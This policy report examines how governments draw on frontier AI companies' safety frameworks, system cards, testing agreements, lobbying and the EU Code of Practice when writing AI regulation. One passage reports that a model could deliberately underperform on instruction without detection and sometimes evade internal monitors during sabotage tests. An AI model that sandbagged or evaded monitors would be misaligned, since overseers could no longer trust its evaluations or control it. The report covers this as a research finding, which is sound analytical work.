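# How governments draw on leading AI companies' practices when writing AI regulation

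## What AI companies do about safety, and why governments look to them

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, codes and official agreements that govern the most capable AI models and the companies that train them. Most of it is recent. The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024, California and New York adopted laws on frontier models in the second half of 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026.

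These rules resemble one another and what the leading companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine texts: six state bills, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, a pledge that companies signed in Seoul, and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. Under all nine, a developer must write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of its models and reduce the risks it finds. More demanding bills failed, including California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that duty.

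### Who holds the knowledge

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the clearest examples. The group is small because training these models takes enormous computing power. American legislators use that computing power to define the group, and their bills typically cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, often with a minimum cost or revenue as well.

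A regulator who wants to know what a leading AI company's newest model can do usually has to ask the company. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the top danger level for cyberattacks in its own safety policy. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the previous night, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It promised to let government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model too, but after it had made its own assessment. Four months earlier, Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself. According to CSIS, that news led the White House to consider government review of the most capable models before release. The order issued in June set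 up only a voluntary scheme.

Outsiders cannot learn everything a company knows about its model by testing the public version. Companies train public models to refuse dangerous requests, so the tests measure those refusals along with the model's abilities. A legislator who wants to require constant monitoring of powerful models also needs to know how much computing power it would take. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts it at roughly 20% of the computing power spent on running the monitored models. Few people outside a frontier developer could produce or check that figure.

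Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), argues that governments are also so far behind in expertise that they often do not know what to ask. He adds that rules written without the companies' knowledge of fast-changing models would be ineffective at best.

### A safety framework, step by step

A safety framework is a company's written policy saying which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because OpenAI has since publicly applied it to a model that crossed its highest threshold.

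OpenAI's framework starts with the dangerous abilities it tracks, which are helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. To be tracked, an ability must offer a plausible and measurable path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that the tools of 2021 could not have caused, and it must be immediate or irreversible.

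Companies then run automated tests on every model that the framework covers, and human experts or outside evaluators can follow with slower work. OpenAI tries to test the model at its strongest, using a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how it tested Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built a private version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both.

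OpenAI compares the results with two thresholds. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. People at OpenAI decide the rating by weighing all the evidence, not test scores alone.

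OpenAI requires adequate protections before release for a model rated High, and during development for one rated Critical. Its policy is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate protections. With Astra, the company paused work that did not meet its new security requirements, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. On September 1 it rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

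At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which top management accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside evaluators may contribute evidence, but they have no vote. The company can also change who is involved. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change and stays more protective than the rival.

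Other companies' frameworks share this structure, though some lack parts of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 had provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. Eight included conditions for halting development, and seven covered how to draw out a model's full ability in tests.

### System cards and incident reports

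In a system card, or model report, a company describes how it tested a new model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on September 3. It gives Astra's rating in each tracked area: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. It also gives the scores behind the biology rating, from four tests of whether the model could coach a novice through laboratory work.

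| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in writing (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

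For three of these tests, OpenAI set the threshold at about the level that the top fifth of human experts reach. Astra passed three of the four tests when OpenAI counted refusals as successes, and the company rated it High as a precaution. On the 60-question test, whether the model passes depends on how refusals are counted. Readers of the card can follow that reasoning but cannot repeat the test, because OpenAI has never published the questions.

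A system card can include findings that are useful to regulators and unflattering to the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarizes the card for Astra, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. However, OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and wrote up the results itself. Nineteen days after publication, it corrected some health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

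An incident report describes something that has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A technical report in August revealed that OpenAI had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

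Companies have internal procedures for handling incidents. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company detects and sorts a possible incident, finds its cause and contains it, then works out whether any law requires a report. The company therefore makes the first judgment about what to tell the authorities. When a report is required, New York allows 72 hours, while California and the EU code set deadlines that vary with the incident's severity.

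### Where these practices came from

In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models. Instead, on July 21 of that year, the White House announced voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces, by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, research social risks such as bias, and apply AI to problems like disease and climate change. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

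The 2023 text contained no thresholds; the companies supplied them. Anthropic put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on September 19, 2023, and Anthropic (2026) says it wanted to give others an example to draw on when they wrote their own. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its framework, which described a team of testers reporting to a Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind published its first version on May 17, 2024, according to *The Frontier Safety Framework*. The companies also borrowed from one another. OpenAI credits METR with the original idea, and its 2025 framework acknowledges the influence of Anthropic and Meta.

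Four days after Google DeepMind's publication, governments at an international summit in Seoul turned this practice into a collective promise. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, eventually 20, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework was to set the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. A company that could not do this was not to develop or deploy the model. CSIS counts the commitments among the lightest of the nine texts it compared and thinks they probably reflect weeks of negotiation with the companies.

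Both pledges are now out of date. The deadline in the Seoul text has passed, federal policy in Washington has turned toward deregulation, and later summits have given more attention to investment and adoption than to safety. How well the signers kept their word matters to anyone deciding whether to copy them. The companies' frameworks are still in place, but they have changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its own framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public.

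### Consulting, copying and delegating

Governments use companies' safety work in different ways. One is consultation, in which officials ask companies for information but make the decisions themselves. For example, the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release. The center draws its own conclusions from these evaluations.

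Governments copy company practice when they turn something companies already do into a legal duty. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework. OpenAI met this requirement with its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, 2026, which also serves as its public summary under the EU code of practice. The Frontier Governance Framework's top cybersecurity tier repeats, almost word for word, the Critical threshold from OpenAI's voluntary framework of April 2025.

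The law did change some things, however. The legal document counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe, while the voluntary one sets the bar at thousands of deaths. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, which the EU expects developers to address. This risk is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from its own framework in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and has set no measurable tiers for it.

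Delegation means letting companies write the rules or check compliance with them. The California law also delegates, because it leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to its framework and decides which are necessary, so a regulated company largely sets the terms it must follow.

Delegation most directly raises the suspicion of regulatory capture, which is industry influence that produces a policy outcome contrary to the public interest. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, told Chalfant that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author." His view is closer to Chilukuri's than it sounds, because he also wants the government to collect as much information from companies as it can. He would probably have little objection to the federal testing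 agreements, but would object strongly to a law under which OpenAI's lawyers update the rules.

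## The channels through which governments consult AI companies

Governments ask AI companies for information both publicly and privately. Anyone can read a company's written comments, but the public learns about a phone call to a president only if someone tells a reporter. Governments can also learn more in private, because a company may confidentially share an unreleased model that it would not describe in a public filing. The European Union went further and drafted a code of practice with companies and other groups.

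### Written consultations

A U.S. federal agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before it settles the final text. Agencies and the White House also request comments when they are only gathering ideas. In March 2025 OpenAI answered one such request from the White House science office with 15 pages of suggestions. One was that the administration consider shielding AI companies from state rules if they voluntarily gave the federal government access to their models (Insurance Journal, 2025). Officials learned from this what OpenAI wanted and what it would trade for it, which is useful in a negotiation but is not technical knowledge.

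A common worry about this channel is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that only they can produce. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 federal consultations related to AI, run by 10 agencies. They kept only consultations that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report, and gathered 13,698 comments. Removing duplicates from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. When they checked it against 101 documents they had marked up by hand, it had caught between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form.

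In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate.

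Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own research more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and 10 of those 38 were businesses. Preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, made up 64% of businesses' self-citations, compared with 39% of universities', though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

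Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give industry little power to capture regulators through information. The conclusion fits what they measured, but they counted sources without examining what each was meant to prove or whether any regulator acted on it. Their business category also includes all kinds of companies, so the results are weak evidence about frontier developers in particular. The most valuable information a frontier developer could give a regulator is an unpublished test result, which would not appear as a citation.

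Earlier research, reviewed by Tran and colleagues, is mixed on whether comments change rules. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have outsized influence on final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. The written record of comments is fairly complete, although Tran and colleagues had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not made public.

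### Asking companies to publish their policies

Before hosting the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so. In late October the government's technology department published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which described nine kinds of practice, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and "responsible capability scaling." Anthropic had put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect about five weeks earlier.

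This method costs a government very little, and because the companies answer in public, rivals and researchers can compare the answers. However, the companies decide what to reveal, and they describe their policies rather than how well those policies work. Outsiders can criticize the practices only after the companies have chosen them. The British paper was not binding, but it put company practice into a government document, and the Seoul commitments followed seven months later.

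### Testing models before release

Testing agreements let officials examine AI models directly. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center versions with weakened or removed safeguards so that refusals do not distort the results. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials from other agencies can take part.

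The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also tests models with the companies' consent. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both.

These arrangements depend on goodwill. Congress has not given CAISI permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes. The Trump administration also renegotiated the first two agreements to fit its own priorities. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but none of the results, so outsiders cannot tell what problems the center found or whether the companies fixed them. Those outsiders include state legislators, even though the states have passed the binding American laws on frontier models.

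### Staff moving between companies and government

Hiring people from AI companies is probably the fastest way for a government to learn how those companies work. The British institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. These recruits know which tests are easy to game and which company claims to doubt. The risk is that they stay loyal to a former employer or hope to return to it.

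CAISI's experience shows that hiring from AI companies also carries a political risk, even when the new official gives up a financial stake. In 2026 the center appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as its director. Burns moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but he held it for only four days. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute.

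People also move from government to the private sector. Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, is now a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and kept his access to the president after leaving that post. The public can usually find out who holds which job, but not what advice they give.

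### Private meetings

In a private meeting, company leaders can speak frankly to the people who decide, and the two sides can bargain quickly and agree on a text before anyone else sees it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched an AI accord at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it himself. Company leaders signed the accord, a set of voluntary promises, at the White House on September 29, 2026. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

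Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials are making such decisions with no political accountability. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. She adds that the accord gives the companies federal approval to meet regularly and set safety standards together, which looks to her like a soft waiver of antitrust law. A company that drafts such a document is in a good position to include a benefit like this.

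### The June 2026 executive order

The best-documented private channel shaped Trump's executive order on access to models before release. In early May 2026, after alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, news outlets reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review. Some officials likened the plan to an "FDA for AI," after the agency that approves new drugs. Officials later made the review voluntary, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*.

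Officials worked on the May draft for weeks with substantial input from the technology industry, according to a Washington Post account relayed in Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*. Under that draft, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with "trusted partners," a group meant to help protect critical infrastructure. Many news reports said the 90 days came before public release, but in the draft passage quoted in Lennett (2026), *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, they end earlier, when developers share the models with trusted partners.

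The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Sacks told officials that he could accept the order but wanted a shorter window. On the night of May 20 he began raising new objections, and the next morning he called Trump. The White House had already invited company chiefs to a signing ceremony that day, and some were on their way. Trump called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand.

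Accounts conflict on who else pressed Trump. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also contacted him before the ceremony. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk called this false, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterward.

Sacks reportedly argued that companies would not dare to release a model without clearance, regardless of the order's terms, and that a future administration could turn the system into a weapon. He also worried that reviews would delay even minor updates. Officials answered that the order did not cover minor updates and would not bind a future president. Some warned that without reviews, China could use newly released models to attack American infrastructure. Sacks's case drew little on technical knowledge that only a company would have. He was mostly predicting how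 officials would behave, which companies can do no better than anyone else.

Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2. The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with trusted partners. The order also rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That clause was already in the May draft, so it did not result from the late pressure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists only one other notable change, which gives the commerce secretary a formal role in the consultations.

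Cooksey, writing for BGR, called the shorter window a "minor win" for the industry in what was otherwise practically the same document. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Cooksey is right that the wording barely changed, but the government lost two-thirds of its maximum testing time. The reported debate barely addressed the technical question of whether 30 days is enough to test a model and warn banks and hospitals about what it can do.

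In the order, Trump told agencies to design the testing framework together with AI developers and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, based on classified tests. The White House finalized the framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but had still not published it as of September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Before the signing, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had warned that an opaque procedure could let an administration block a model for political reasons (Engadget, *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity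 order*).

### Companies' own proposals for laws

Companies also publish the rules they would like to see, which gives legislators worked-out options that the public can read too. A proposal may still not be adopted. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) notes that Congress has a history of getting stuck on technology policy.

Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues compared the positions of five companies that November in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (2026). The table combines their comparison with the companies' own papers. Its last column covers preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. The Microsoft row relies mainly on a 2023 document, so the company's view may have changed.

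| Company | Control over releases | Audits | Preemption of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency could fine developers or bar new releases | Independent evaluators regularly review the risks and publish their findings | Only if the federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal, and then narrowly |
| OpenAI | CAISI tests the most capable models; no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits in every state law | Matching state laws lead to a national standard |
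| Google | Developers certify their own compliance before release | Annual audits of whether a company followed its own framework | Federal lead on national security; no explicit position on preemption |
| Microsoft | A regulator licenses powerful models and data centers | Outside testing as part of licensing | Its president, Brad Smith, has criticized the current patchwork of rules |
| Meta | No review before release; officials see partly trained models instead | Not mentioned | No position recorded |

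The companies disagree most about whether anyone else should be able to stop a release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) goes well beyond the transparency rules the company proposed in 2025. It would let an agency act if a developer skipped a required report, if an evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic presents this as a set of options, and under one of them the agency could act only by going to court. Its proposals on evaluators are more definite. Each large developer would have to engage at least one evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report. To keep companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

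Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. FARO is partly modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry would fund FARO, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. A federal agency would supervise it and hold a final veto. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its published safety framework.

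At first, auditors under Google's proposal would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to the findings before the report became final, and only FARO would receive the report. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, although the white paper itself allows for mandatory and more substantive audits later.

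FARO could pay salaries high enough to attract experts, which government agencies struggle to do. But the companies would help govern the body that judges them, and the public would not see the audits. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes the broader criticism that Google helps define what counts as an AI problem by proposing a special regulator for national security risks and leaving everyday harms mostly to existing law.

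In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration circulated a draft order for a similar self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now building one of their own, with no agency overseeing it.

OpenAI's position on state AI regulation has changed since 2024, when it lobbied Governor Newsom to veto S.B. 1047, which would have required outside audits, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial*. In 2025 it asked for relief from state rules. By mid-2026 it was promoting "reverse federalism," in which states pass matching laws that add up to a national standard. It also endorsed Illinois's mandatory audits, which pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, according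 to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

One practical reason for the change, according to Politico, was that the industry's push for a friendly federal law was foundering. OpenAI's support also has limits. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* presents published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits as the essential elements of a state law, and warns of "policy creep" beyond them.

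Disagreement among the companies can help legislators. If one company tells them a rule is unworkable, they can check whether a rival has already proposed it. Meta maintains that delaying a release by even a month could cost the United States its lead, but Anthropic is willing to discuss government power to block a release, and Microsoft proposed licensing in 2023.

### Close consultation or distance

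In April 2026, Chalfant asked three people how much AI companies should influence the rules that govern them. Chilukuri favors close consultation because officials lack the companies' expertise. He thinks closing that gap will take time and that governments cannot wait. He also complains that campaign money and the revolving door have destroyed much of the trust that consultation requires.

Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with the pro-AI political fund Leading the Future, goes further. He calls it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length, and predicts that rules written that way would be obsolete almost at once. He also wants academics and voters to have a role. His group has an obvious interest in governments consulting the industry, though that doesn't make his prediction wrong.

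Hauser argues that legislators should keep their distance from AI companies because of the companies' motives. In his view, corporations exist to enrich their shareholders, and the largest shareholders in AI companies are often foreign state funds or oligarchs. Legislators therefore cannot assume that a company's advice serves the public, however expert it is.

The practical difficulty is learning from the companies without giving them influence. CAISI's testing agreements come fairly close to this, because officials reach their own conclusions. Industry had weeks to comment on the executive order, yet a private objection still stopped the signing at the last minute. A government also needs its own experts to keep its distance from the companies, and the White House had just pushed one out of CAISI.

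Testing gives governments the strongest evidence, while private meetings leave the least for anyone else to check.

| Channel | Value to the government | Main risk | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written consultations | Views and sources from many sides | Companies leave out what only they know | Nearly complete |
| Published company policies | Answers that outsiders can compare | Companies choose what to reveal | Complete, but only for what they publish |
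| Testing agreements | Direct evidence about unreleased models | Companies or a new administration can change the terms | Few results |
| Staff moves | Working knowledge of how companies operate | Loyalty to a past or future employer; political removals | Job changes, but not the advice given |
| Private meetings | Frank talk and quick bargaining | A few people can change a rule before others can respond | Mostly leaks |
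| Companies' own proposals | Detailed options and visible disagreements | Companies define the problem to suit themselves | Complete |

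## Drafting rules jointly with companies: the EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, frontier developers helped shape the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice before it applied to them. The code is a detailed text that companies may follow to show that they comply with a broader law, the AI Act. Developers met for about nine months with the independent experts who were drafting it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the final text on July 10, 2025.

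### Why the AI Act left the details to a code

The AI Act sets extra duties for companies whose general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, pose "systemic risk." The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these companies to test the models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay," and protect the models against cyberattacks. It does not specify which tests to run, what level of risk is acceptable, or how many days a company has to report an incident.

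Like much EU product law, the AI Act sets goals and leaves technical standards bodies to work out the details. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the Commission wanted to use outside technical expertise and to keep the law from becoming outdated as the technology changed. The standards could take up to three years, but the duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, so the code was meant to serve until the standards were ready.

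*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 study by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, gives a less flattering explanation. It says that after heavy lobbying, negotiators severely weakened most binding duties for general-purpose models during a 36-hour session in December 2023 and moved important safeguards into a voluntary code. Both explanations can be true, because a fast-moving technology is a good reason to keep details out of a statute, and companies also have more chances to influence a code. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, all the major technology companies saw taking part as a strategic way to shape the rules.

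### What a company gains by signing

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act either way. A company that signs can show compliance by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these rules, also chairs a task force on which signatories discuss how to apply the code. Torchio and Goodger write that the office promised signatories a one-year grace period for new models and more leniency when it considers fines.

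A company that does not sign the code has to prove that its own methods meet the law's requirements. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, expect this to take extensive effort. They add that the Commission can formally adopt the code, which would make it the official benchmark even for companies that refused to sign.

The AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August 2026, can still find fault with a company that signs the code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) write in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance." This is weaker than the "presumption of conformity" described in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, under which regulators assume that a company that follows the code is obeying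 the law.

### How the drafting worked

No EU law sets out how to draft a code of practice, so the Commission had wide discretion over the procedure. The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and ran a first consultation, which drew 427 submissions. It then appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs, choosing them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

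The chairs led four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three dealt only with models that pose systemic risk, and covered how to assess the risks, which technical protections to use and how companies should organize themselves. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening session on September 30, 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

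Companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the chairs, the first on October 23, before the chairs had published a draft. The chairs published the first draft in November and received 354 written responses. The second draft followed on December 19 and drew 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The third came out on March 11, 2025, and participants had until March 30 to respond. After each draft, the working groups met online and the companies met the chairs again.

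The chairs missed the legal deadline of May 2 and finished about three weeks before the duties took effect. By then the safety part had shrunk from 16 commitments in the third draft to 10. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for that part acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" but call it the best framework of its kind in the world. They had assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and they warn that the law's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

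### Third-party evaluation

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their models but, as CSIS notes, does not require them to let outsiders do it. The chairs added outside testing in the first draft of the Code. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the draft as requiring companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment," for example by the AI Office or third-party evaluators.

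Companies objected especially to the access that evaluators would get. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that evaluators could request time, engineering support, computing power and "non-restrictive" access to models. It says this goes far beyond the existing practice of giving a few chosen assessors access under strict conditions. The paper asks the chairs to accept other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research and rewards for people who find flaws.

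The third draft kept the requirement and, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that industry groups called the assessments "burdensome." The think tank interface wanted a firmer rule. Its *Position Statement* recommends outside assessment by default, exempting only companies that have searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor.

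The final text is close to interface's proposal. Before release, signatories must have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. One applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, such as through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

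The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Its scores on relevant tests must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that add no real risk, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a more capable flagship usually could not. The exception has a gap, because a model on the market before July 10, 2025 can serve as the comparison even if no outsider ever tested it, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

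The evaluators must be financially independent of the company and outside its control. They receive "adequate" access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The text treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. It also bars companies from storing or analyzing evaluators' inputs or the model's responses without permission. Industry got the requirement for "non-restrictive" access removed but lost its larger argument that outside scrutiny after release should be enough.

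### Discrimination and other fundamental rights

The first draft, which the European Commission released in November 2024, required companies to treat six risks as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, manipulation and "large-scale discrimination." The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has a mandatory list of five risks, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination," and a list of "additional risks for consideration," including privacy violations and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

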